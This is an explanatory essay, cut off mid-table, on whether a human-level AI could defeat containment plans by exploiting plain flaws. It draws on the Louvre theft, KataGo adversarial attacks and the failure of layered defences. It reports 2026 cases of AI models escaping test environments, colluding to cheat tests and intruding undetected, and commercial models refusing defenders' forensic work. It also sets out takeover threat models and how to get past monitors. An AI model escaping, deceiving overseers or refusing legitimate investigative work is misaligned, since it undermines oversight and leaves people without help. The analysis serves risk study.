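# Could an AI defeat human plans by finding flaws faster than people can respond?

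## What the argument claims

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable a system would have to be to defeat the people trying to contain it. Some have long held that it would have to be far more intelligent than any human, while others think a much less capable system could do it. A plan, in this argument, is any arrangement of rules, technology and people meant to keep an AI, or some other attacker, from causing harm. Real plans have weak points, many of them obvious, and an AI no better than a skilled professional might find one and use it before anybody could react. Most of the terms used to describe this come from computer security, but a burglary is an easier example to follow.

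### The window at the Louvre

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves raised a lifting platform against the river side of the Louvre, broke through a glass balcony door and left a few minutes later with crown jewels worth an estimated €88 million. Inspectors from the French culture ministry investigated the theft and testified under oath to a National Assembly committee on 5 February 2026. According to the record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), much of the museum's security worked. The window alarm went off within two seconds, the display case alarms went off immediately, and the guards followed their instructions to get visitors to safety.

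The failures were ordinary. Only one of the two outdoor cameras near the spot was on. It filmed the thieves' preparations, but the control room had too few screens, and nobody called up the picture until 9.38. Soufi Burridge and Shalvey (2025) estimate in *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier* that this was about four minutes into the robbery. The control room had already called the police at 9.35 and 33 seconds, but without telling them exactly where the thieves had got in. Officers headed for the glass pyramid at the main entrance and crossed paths with the thieves, who were already leaving. The inspectors thought another thirty seconds might have been enough to stop them.

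The window glass held for a few seconds. Auditors from the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had recommended strengthening it (in 2018 according to the inspectors, in 2019 according to Smithsonian Magazine) and had pointed out that an extendable ladder would reach the balcony. The museum acted on the display cases but largely left the window alone, partly because different departments ran the palace and the exhibition rooms. It also decided not to reinstall a protective grille. The museum rated intrusion 8 out of 64 in its risk register, in the green zone, down from 12 the year before. The audit had included a photograph illustrating such a break-in, but a week after the theft the head of surveillance wrote to the museum's president that nobody had envisaged it.

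### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw is a point at which a plan or system does not do what its makers rely on it to do. The Louvre, for example, relied on the glass to hold until somebody came. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2021) distinguishes ordinary software bugs from vulnerabilities. Modern applications have hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of them so obscure that users never encounter them. A vulnerability, the kind of flaw that matters here, is a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose and gain something from.

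An exploit is a working way to use a flaw. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate steps. Getting into the Louvre, for example, took a lift, tools and good timing as well as knowing that the glass was weak. An AI could in principle be good at one step and poor at the other.

A patch repairs a software flaw, but it protects only the systems where someone has installed it. The Louvre's equivalent was the grille it fitted after the theft. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet repaired, so even a careful user has no patch to install. In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of its test environment after finding a zero-day there, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026).

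The window of exposure, which is easily confused with response time, runs from the moment an attacker could use a flaw to the moment somebody closes it. Response time is how long people need, once an attack has begun, to notice it, decide what to do and do it. At the Louvre, the window of exposure lasted at least six or seven years, counting only from the audit, while the response time was a matter of minutes. A long window gives an attacker time to search and prepare. Once the attack begins, whether defenders can still save anything depends on how quickly they respond, and an organisation that left a flaw open for years may respond half a minute too late.

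### The six premises

Set out step by step, the argument has six premises.

1. Skill. An AI of about expert human ability can find flaws in real plans, and many of these flaws are plain.
2. Sufficiency. One flaw can be enough to defeat a plan.
3. Supply. Defenders cannot remove every flaw beforehand.
4. Speed. The AI uses the flaw before people respond.
5. Transfer. What holds for software also holds for plans made of people and institutions.
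6. No match. The defenders lack comparable help.

This argument is a reconstruction. No single author defends all six premises, and some writers associated with one premise have said things that are hard to reconcile with another.

"Expert human ability" in the skill premise means human-level AI, which is about as good as skilled professionals at the task, regardless of its speed or how many copies are running. Holden Karnofsky, the writer most associated with the view that nothing cleverer is needed, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human capabilities could still overpower humanity. However, his main route depends on numbers and resources (several hundred million copies at the outset, on one estimate), not on a single overlooked weakness. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* comes closer to the premise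 as worded, remarking that AI agents need not be better than people at a task to be useful to an attacker, but only excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. On whether the flaws are plain, the experts Axios consulted attributed the escapes of 2026 to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI, doubts that "human-level" describes any real stage of AI development. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts that weaker AIs will have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. The skill premise avoids this objection if it refers to one task at a time, because an AI can be as good as an ordinary professional at finding flaws and hopeless at something else.

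Sufficiency and supply together make up what security people call the attacker's advantage, which is that the attacker needs only one flaw while the defender must close them all. Schneier's example is the credit-reporting company Equifax. In 2017 Chinese military hackers used a flaw in one software package to enter a complaints website, and over four months they took personal information about 147 million people. The case is imperfect support for the sufficiency premise, because the flaw only let the intruders in. They used usernames and passwords they found inside to get further, and better inner barriers might have stopped them there. Defence in depth means arranging several layers of protection so that passing one does not defeat the whole plan.

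The supply premise is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote two posts on the "security mindset" in 2017. A later forum post, *Security Mindset*, summarises their point: a designer could go on spotting and patching weak points forever without ending up with a secure system. This criticises one way of working, but it does not follow that no design could be secure, and the supply premise needs something closer to that stronger claim. Leftover flaws matter so much because somebody is looking for them. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes computer security as presuming an intelligent adversary who tries to detect and exploit any flaw. Such an adversary may find within a week a bug that no user would hit by accident in twenty years.

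The speed premise could hold because AI is fast or because people are slow. *The Problem* emphasizes AI's speed, noting that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, though this does not translate directly into how fast an AI can break into a system. In MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, Duncan Sabien focuses on people's slowness. Sabien argues that people will willingly hand important systems over to AI and will by default miss whatever narrow chance there is to take them back, because a large shutdown requires agreement that existing institutions cannot produce. Sabien is writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But the point about institutions concerns people, so it would also apply to a less capable AI if that AI were already as deeply embedded in the economy.

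The incidents so far support the claim that people respond slowly better than the claim that AI finds flaws quickly, because models that go unnoticed do not need to be quick. OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks that models under test were colluding to cheat, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The models eventually reached the internet, and two days after staff cleaned up the compromised system, the models broke out again, also undetected. Models belonging to Anthropic, another leading developer, got into three outside organisations during testing, and two of the three did not notice, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

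Schneier is the main source for the claim that the ability to find flaws transfers from software to other systems. *The Coming AI Hackers* treats tax codes, markets and political institutions as systems of rules with vulnerabilities, and notes that patching a law can take years. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), prompted by a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, predicts a similar "deluge" in other systems of rules. The Louvre theft shows that a plan relying on guards, departments and glass can have a plain flaw. The Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, also had one. Neither case shows that an AI could have found and used the flaw, and the Louvre theft was carried out by people using a lift.

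Proponents spell out the no-match premise least, and the evidence on it is mixed. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an entire intrusion over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI tools raised the alarm and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. But the defenders did not have AI help on the same terms as the attacker, because the commercial models they tried first refused the work. Those models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines.

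### The older argument about superintelligence

The better-known case for worrying about AI assumes much greater abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, it could do its own research into building better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate human psychology, generate vast wealth, devise better plans than any human could imagine (and avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop), and develop weapons powerful enough to overpower human militaries. Both arguments involve hacking, but Bostrom's AI wins because its opponents cannot foresee what it will invent or plan, whereas the defenders in the six-premise argument could have foreseen the flaw that defeats them. Sometimes they had already been shown it, as when a consultant sent the Louvre a picture of its weak point.

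People disagree about whether a very capable AI would defeat human plans by exploiting ordinary flaws or by inventing something nobody can foresee. The forum post *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) observes that chess computers beat people while playing ugly-looking moves and valuing the pieces roughly as humans had since the eighteenth century. It predicts that an AI's victory over humanity will look similarly unimpressive. Sabien draws the opposite lesson from Go, where the best human players still fail to understand much of what the program AlphaZero does. Both could be right, since they describe different games. The argument from ordinary flaws has the advantage that people can check it now against past break-ins and plans that have held, whereas nobody can examine an invention that is assumed to be unforeseeable.

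Both arguments leave aside whether an AI would want to defeat anyone. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks what would happen. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with MIRI's president Nate Soares, likewise treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right aims and a hostile AI's chances of success as separate open questions. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence about ability, but they are weak evidence of hostility because, according to Axios, the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into real systems while trying to complete the security tests they had been set.

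### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Writers who use this argument readily switch between a weak conclusion, that some human plans would fail against a human-level AI, and a strong one, that any human plan would. The six premises would have to establish very different things to support each conclusion.

| Premise | "Some plans would fail" | "Any human plan would fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The AI finds a usable flaw in some plans | The AI finds a usable flaw in every plan |
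| Sufficiency | In those plans, the flaw is enough | No plan has further layers that hold |
| Supply | Adds nothing: a flaw the AI finds is one the defenders left | No amount of preparation leaves a plan without a usable flaw |
| Speed | People are too late in those cases | People are too late every time |
| Transfer | Matters only where the plan depends on people or institutions | Necessary, since many plans do |
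| No match | Unnecessary | Necessary: no defender with AI help closes the gap |

The weak conclusion therefore requires skill, sufficiency and speed to hold only some of the time. It is hard to deny, because human thieves met the same conditions at the Louvre without AI, and AI agents have now met them against software, though in tests where the developers had relaxed the models' safeguards. But since humans can meet these conditions too, the conclusion is not yet much of a claim about AI.

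The strong conclusion follows only if all six premises are true without exception, and a single plan that reliably holds against a capable AI would refute it. If a premise fails only in part, a narrower conclusion still stands. For instance, if defence in depth works for organisations that can afford it, the argument still applies to everyone else.

How much this matters in practice depends on which plan fails. The Louvre could fit its grille afterwards, but some failures would leave nobody able to try again, so security against them has to work the first time. MIRI makes this point about giving a superintelligence the right goals, where it expects developers to face many problems "on the first critical try". The point applies equally to a plan for containing a less capable system if the escape could not be reversed. For such a plan, the weak conclusion may be enough to worry about, because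 knowing that other plans would have held would be little comfort.

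## Why human-level skill might be enough

The skill premise is that an AI of expert human ability can find flaws in real plans. It might hold because enormous numbers of copies of the AI are running, or because the defences are poorly maintained. Karnofsky argues from the number of copies, while most of the evidence from 2026 is about poorly maintained defences.

### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky made his case in 2022, partly for readers who doubted that an AI could become vastly cleverer than people. Rob Wiblin interviewed him a year later for a podcast episode, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). Karnofsky said there that anyone sceptical of superintelligence could simply forget about it, since AIs of human ability might take control if there were enough of them. (He also reminded listeners that his wife is president of Anthropic.)

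In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed that training the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running time for a single copy. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing again to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this number of copies as a starting point, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run on less computing.

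The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system from a single training run. Karnofsky took the framework from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and chose figures that fit an early date, noting that a later date would only make the estimate larger. His conclusion also requires the copies to work together against people. One objection is that rival AIs would keep each other in check, but Karnofsky supposes that they would side with one another.

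The figures are now mainly of historical interest. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an AI for which the resources used in training could run "millions of instances", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on computing clusters of the size projected for about 2027. A million copies at a hundred times human speed would do about as much thinking in a year as a hundred million people, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Amodei's description therefore supports Karnofsky's arithmetic, but it doesn't support the claim that human-level ability is enough, because Amodei's AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

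Having many copies would also help AIs find overlooked weaknesses, because the copies can divide up the search and only one has to succeed. Suppose a single copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw in a week. A thousand copies searching independently would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and five thousand would have a chance above 99 per cent. Real copies would do worse, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

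A bigger difficulty in applying the numbers to a containment plan is that the hundreds of millions of copies exist only if somebody runs them, and a successfully contained AI does not decide how many copies run. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that companies have already deployed widely. It is much weaker for a single AI in a test environment, which has to find a flaw with whatever computing power its developers have given it.

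### Why plain flaws matter most

Yudkowsky points out that human researchers have already done things in computer security that a careful sceptic would have called impossible, so an AI would not have to be superhuman to surprise the people guarding it. Most attackers never need to do anything so impressive, because they can take the easiest way in, which is usually one the defenders knew about or could easily have found.

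Neglected updates are the simplest example. When a software maker publishes a patch, it also reveals that the software had a flaw, and anyone who delays installing the patch still has that flaw. Another example is a password that opens several systems, or that still works after its owner has stopped needing it, which can turn a small break-in into a large one, as at Equifax. Outside suppliers are harder to deal with, because an organisation connects their software to its own systems but usually cannot inspect or repair it.

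A plan can also develop flaws when somebody suspends a rule for a sensible reason, such as convenience or a deadline, and the written plan no longer describes the one in operation. The Louvre did this when it decided to do without its grille, and in a way so did the developers when they relaxed their models' safeguards during the tests of 2026. Finding these flaws takes competence and thoroughness rather than brilliance. An attacker has to keep working through a long list of dull possibilities, which is work that suits software well.

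The best evidence that real attackers use AI in this way comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers. On 24 November 2026, in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency also said that the attackers were not exploiting any "new or novel" weaknesses, and that their AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and had let attackers run more of them. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

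This is close to what the skill premise predicts, with two qualifications. People ran these attacks and chose the targets, so the attacks are evidence about AI as a tool. The NCSC can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and attacks through unknown flaws are less likely to be among them. Plain flaws may therefore account for a somewhat smaller share of attacks than its count suggests.

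Attackers' methods may also be changing. They had mostly been combining ready-made software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. A week later, the NCSC published a sterner post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November statement is good evidence that plain flaws were enough for attackers that autumn, but not that attackers will keep relying on them.

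### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The agents got in through business software made by other companies in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

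The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) draws on the Washington Post to give both companies' accounts. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for and report flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days attacking software that Anthropic had written itself, without success. Cathedral then turned to the products that Anthropic, like many companies, buys for sales and administration. Through these, the agents reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff chats about advanced AI models.

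Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records. They had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a repair.

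In its draft report, Cathedral called the episode a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger the country's most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not been open about everything it did inside. Cathedral maintained that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem, a version of which exists at every company that connects outside software to its systems. He also thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

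Neither company is a neutral source, since Cathedral sells protection against this sort of attack and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But their accounts fit together well on the point that matters for the skill premise. The software Anthropic had written withstood attack for days, while the software it had bought was breached in hours. (If Anthropic is right about the earlier attempts, the "12 hours" figure leaves out most of the time Cathedral spent.) It is harder to tell how much of this was due to AI, because Cathedral's staff picked the target and ran the agents, and no human team attempted the same thing for comparison.

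### A weak player against a strong one

In real break-ins, it is hard to tell how much is due to the attacker's skill and how much to the defender's carelessness. Some experiments with the board game Go separate the two better. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human professional. It learned the game by playing against itself, which ought to have exposed any easy way of beating it and improved its defence.

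Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check what the copy would play in any position, but had no access to its inner workings. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead, and the researchers stopped it by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass.

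They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a much deeper flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until the attacker is one move from capturing the whole group. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo set to examine about 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

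Human amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it wins against a program that beats professionals by exploiting a blind spot. The same trick worked on other leading Go programs without further training of the attacker. Human experts who studied the games learned the trick and could then beat these programs consistently without a computer's help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training to repair the weakness. A version from May 2023 won 94.1 per cent of its games against the original attacker without looking ahead, according to the research team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the developer's repairs and two defences of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and they built a Go program on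 a different type of neural network. But newly trained attackers beat all of these defences. The table gives some of the results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Positions examined per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, with the passing rule | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 95.7% |
| KataGo, 2022, without the passing rule | 10 million | Original ring attack | 72% |
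| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New trick, without a ring | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Attacker from the final round | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Newly trained ring attack | 81% |

After the repairs, attackers won less often against a KataGo that looked far ahead, and training them against it took more computing. But they still needed much less computing than the defence. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of what went into its opponent.

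KataGo's developers were still training it to remove blind spots during 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. That December, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed KataGo's vulnerability to attacks that exploit such blind spots among the known imperfections of top Go programs.

These experiments show that finding an opponent's flaws is a different skill from being good at what the opponent does. A party that is weaker overall can therefore win reliably, which removes one reason to think an AI would have to be more capable than people overall before it could defeat their plans.

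The KataGo games don't show that an AI could defeat human plans by finding their flaws, because the victim was a machine. KataGo never changed during the games, and the attacker could practise on a perfect copy indefinitely. An attacker can do the same with commercial software, but hardly with a security team or a government. Novices can also understand the ring attack once somebody explains it, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations of it after training on a great many examples. A human opponent would probably have lost to it only a few times. However, that would be enough for an attacker who needs to win only once, and people don't always repair a weakness they understand, as happened at the Louvre.

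### Whether diligence is the remedy

If an AI would defeat human plans mainly through plain flaws, defending against it does not seem to require a new theory of AI risk. Organisations should install their updates, withdraw access that people no longer need and keep an eye on their suppliers. This is more or less what the authorities recommend. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, for instance, lists five urgent steps for organisations to take against the threat from the most advanced AI. The failed attack on Anthropic's software suggests that these precautions are effective. They raise the level of skill an attacker needs, and an AI of merely professional ability might be unable to defeat a plan without plain flaws.

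The usual reply is that people have long had this advice and have not followed it. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that could uncover longstanding weaknesses. Woollacott (2026) reported in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that operators of critical infrastructure in particular needed to invest much more.

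The job is also growing. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to uncover hidden flaws so quickly that organisations will face a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across all their systems. According to The Record, this work will come on top of decades of technical debt, meaning old systems and postponed repairs. The effort that was enough for an organisation in 2024 may therefore be too little in 2027.

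The Anthropic example doesn't fully support either side. The company had money, specialists and every reason to be careful, and a supplier's software still let the agents in. But Stamos thought it could have done better, so the lapse was avoidable. The objection does show that the skill premise depends on people's habit of leaving plain flaws in place, which they could in principle change. The people running a single containment plan, with few suppliers and strict limits on exceptions, have a fair chance of being diligent enough to stop an attacker of ordinary skill. It would be rash to expect the same diligence from every hospital, power company and ministry at once.

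### Whether intelligence wins conflicts

In an essay for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace argues that human power comes from accumulated knowledge and from institutions that let people work together. She therefore doubts the common argument that, because humans dominate other species by being cleverer, something cleverer still would dominate humans. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in twenty-first-century America can order drinks from across the oceans. By this reasoning, an AI that was only as smart as a human, and had no such knowledge or institutions to draw on, would achieve next to nothing.

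Grace argues that intelligence is a modest advantage even within one society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them. Its owners, for example, would probably keep whatever it earned.

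Grace grants that AI systems can probably learn most of what society knows by reading, and guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Grace also thinks the outcome would depend on how much intellectual work the AIs could do in total. They probably could not take over the world if they amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably could if they amounted to a million present-day civilisations. Karnofsky's view is similar, in that both care more about the number of AIs than about individual brilliance. They differ mainly over how quickly that number would grow and whether the AIs would be working for themselves.

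The objection therefore weakens the older argument about superintelligence more than the argument from plain flaws. An AI would have to outdo a whole society to build a better weapon than the Manhattan Project did, but it only has to find where a plan fails to get past it. The program that beat KataGo was not generally superior, and the Louvre thieves had far less power than the French state. Grace's doubt applies more strongly once the attacker is inside. A break-in doesn't automatically provide the resources and cooperation an AI would need to keep what it has gained, and people could still refuse to supply them. For example, Cathedral's agents got into one of the world's leading AI companies and took meeting notes, salary details and some office chat.

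## One open flaw against many defences

Finding a flaw matters only if the flaw is enough to defeat the plan. The sufficiency premise is that it is enough. One short calculation makes this premise look almost certain, while another makes it look doubtful. Which calculation fits better depends on the plan.

### Parts and steps

Suppose a plan has n parts, each sound with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every part is sound is pⁿ, so the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − pⁿ. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, a plan with 50 parts has about a 39 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and a plan with 200 parts has about an 87 per cent chance. To lower the larger plan's chance to 5 per cent, its makers would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in every part from one in 100 to about one in 3,900.

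But the flaw is usually only a way in, as it was at Equifax, and somebody may notice the intruder at any later point. If an attack takes k steps and each goes unnoticed with probability q, the whole attack goes unnoticed with probability qᵏ. If q is 90 per cent, an attacker has about a 43 per cent chance of completing eight steps unnoticed, and about a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the research with advisers from 30 countries. Its October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers can cause damage with only one critical flaw, while defenders must find and patch every flaw to guarantee security. But an attack commonly takes several actions, and each gives defenders a chance to detect it. The update concludes that it is unclear how AI will change the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker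 must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

The comparison between one flaw and all flaws uses a different standard for each side. It counts some damage as success for the attacker but requires the defender to guarantee security. Most defenders would settle for a low chance of serious damage, and they can achieve that with many flaws still open.

Defenders probably gain less protection from the length of an attack than they did when the update appeared. At that time, Bengio and colleagues still saw significant weaknesses in how AI systems carried out a full attack without human guidance. The autonomous intrusion at Hugging Face came nine months later. But the company noticed it, so a long attack still gives defenders more chances to notice it than a short one.

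### Second chances

The figure of 43 per cent is for a single attempt. An attacker that can fail without consequence and start again has about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the defenders notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 43 per cent. The table also shows the case where they notice every failed attempt but shut the attacker out only half the time.

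| Length of attack | One attempt | Five free attempts | Five attempts, shut out half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps | 43% | 94% | 60% |
| Twenty steps | 12% | 48% | 21% |

Real attempts are seldom independent. If the first fails because the defence is solid at that point, four more of the same kind will fail too, so 94 per cent is too high. The figure may be too low if the attacker learns from each failure.

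An attacker gains most from attempts the defenders never see, such as practice on its own copy of a commercial program. It can then test most of the steps before it turns to the real target. People containing an AI can make this harder by giving it no copy of their defences to practise on, and by ending the run at the first alarm. But they have to actually shut the attacker out, which OpenAI's clean-up of its compromised test system failed to do.

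### What the independence assumption hides

Both formulas assume that each part or step fails independently of the rest, although real ones may share a designer, a supplier or a power supply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves that when failures tend to happen together, this assumption overstates the chance that at least one part fails and understates the chance that all the backups fail at once. In the extreme case, where the 200 parts are either all sound or all faulty, the chance of any flaw is 1 per cent instead of 87, but when it happens nothing in the plan works.

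The chances of detection at each step may also be linked. If nobody is looking at the screens, an intruder who gets past one camera will get past the others too. If eight steps are perfectly linked and each has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of completing all eight unnoticed.

The calculation for parts also treats every flaw as useful to an attacker. Some are useless because the attacker can't reach them or because there is nothing valuable behind them. If only one flaw in ten is useful, the chance that the 200-part plan contains a useful one falls to about 18 per cent. The attacker then has to sort the useful flaws from the useless ones, which takes time, though AI reduces the effort.

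### Real and apparent layers

Defence in depth relies on backups failing at different times. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the November update in the same series, illustrates the idea with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack can stop anything that doesn't meet a hole in every slice. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the layers fail together. Ten independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

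Even a rare shared cause of failure can make barriers much more likely to fail together. Suppose two barriers each fail independently once in 100 times, so that both fail once in 10,000. If a power cut also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about eleven times in 10,000, and the power cut causes ten of those failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, notes that barriers are less likely to fail together if they rely on different measurements, technologies, signal routes or power sources.

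Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take place, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5 per cent of these actions. Together they missed 5.2 per cent, but would have missed only 1.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent alone but only 1.3 per cent when combined with one AI checker, close to the rate expected from independent errors. By Yang's measure, two AI checkers were equivalent to between about 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, depending on how one counts cases referred to a human.

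Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole defence either. Yang found that extra rules cut the number of cases the rule set missed by a fifth, but the combined safeguards caught no more than before because the AI checkers were already catching those cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each one adds.

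Using separate teams to build the layers does not guarantee that the layers will fail independently. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) cites older work by Knight and Leveson that found high rates of common-cause failure in software. One reason is that some cases are difficult for everyone, so teams working separately can still make the same mistake.

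Layered defences are weaker against an intelligent attacker, who looks for whatever all the layers miss. Yang's test included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from one. If an attacker could make a hundred independent attempts against a pair of layers that misses 1.3 per cent of them, at least one would get through more than 70 per cent of the time, so even good layers need a limit on retries.

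By Anthropic's own account, its inner barriers held against Cathedral's agents, whereas at Equifax, getting past one barrier weakened the next. The Louvre's alarms, cameras and guards all relied on the police arriving in time, so they weren't independent layers.

Defences can also fail together because of how an organisation is run. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. One was an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company under pressure to release a product might shorten its tests, relax its monitoring and postpone its repairs, weakening three apparently separate defences at once.

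### When both sides spend more

So far we have assumed that the defences stay the same while the attacker works on them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. Some earlier definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, it would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the amounts. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because the attacker can go round it. They suggest that France might have fared notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason for not extending the Maginot Line.

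In their model of software, a system contains ten flaws, and each unit of effort a side spends finds one of them at random. The attacker cannot use a flaw that the defender has also found. When both sides spend x units, the attacker finds x flaws and the defender misses, on average, a fraction (10 − x)/10 of these, which leaves the attacker with an average of x(10 − x)/10 zero-days. The last column of the table adds a further calculation, the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day if each side finds exactly x flaws.

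| Effort by each side | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender missed | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one |
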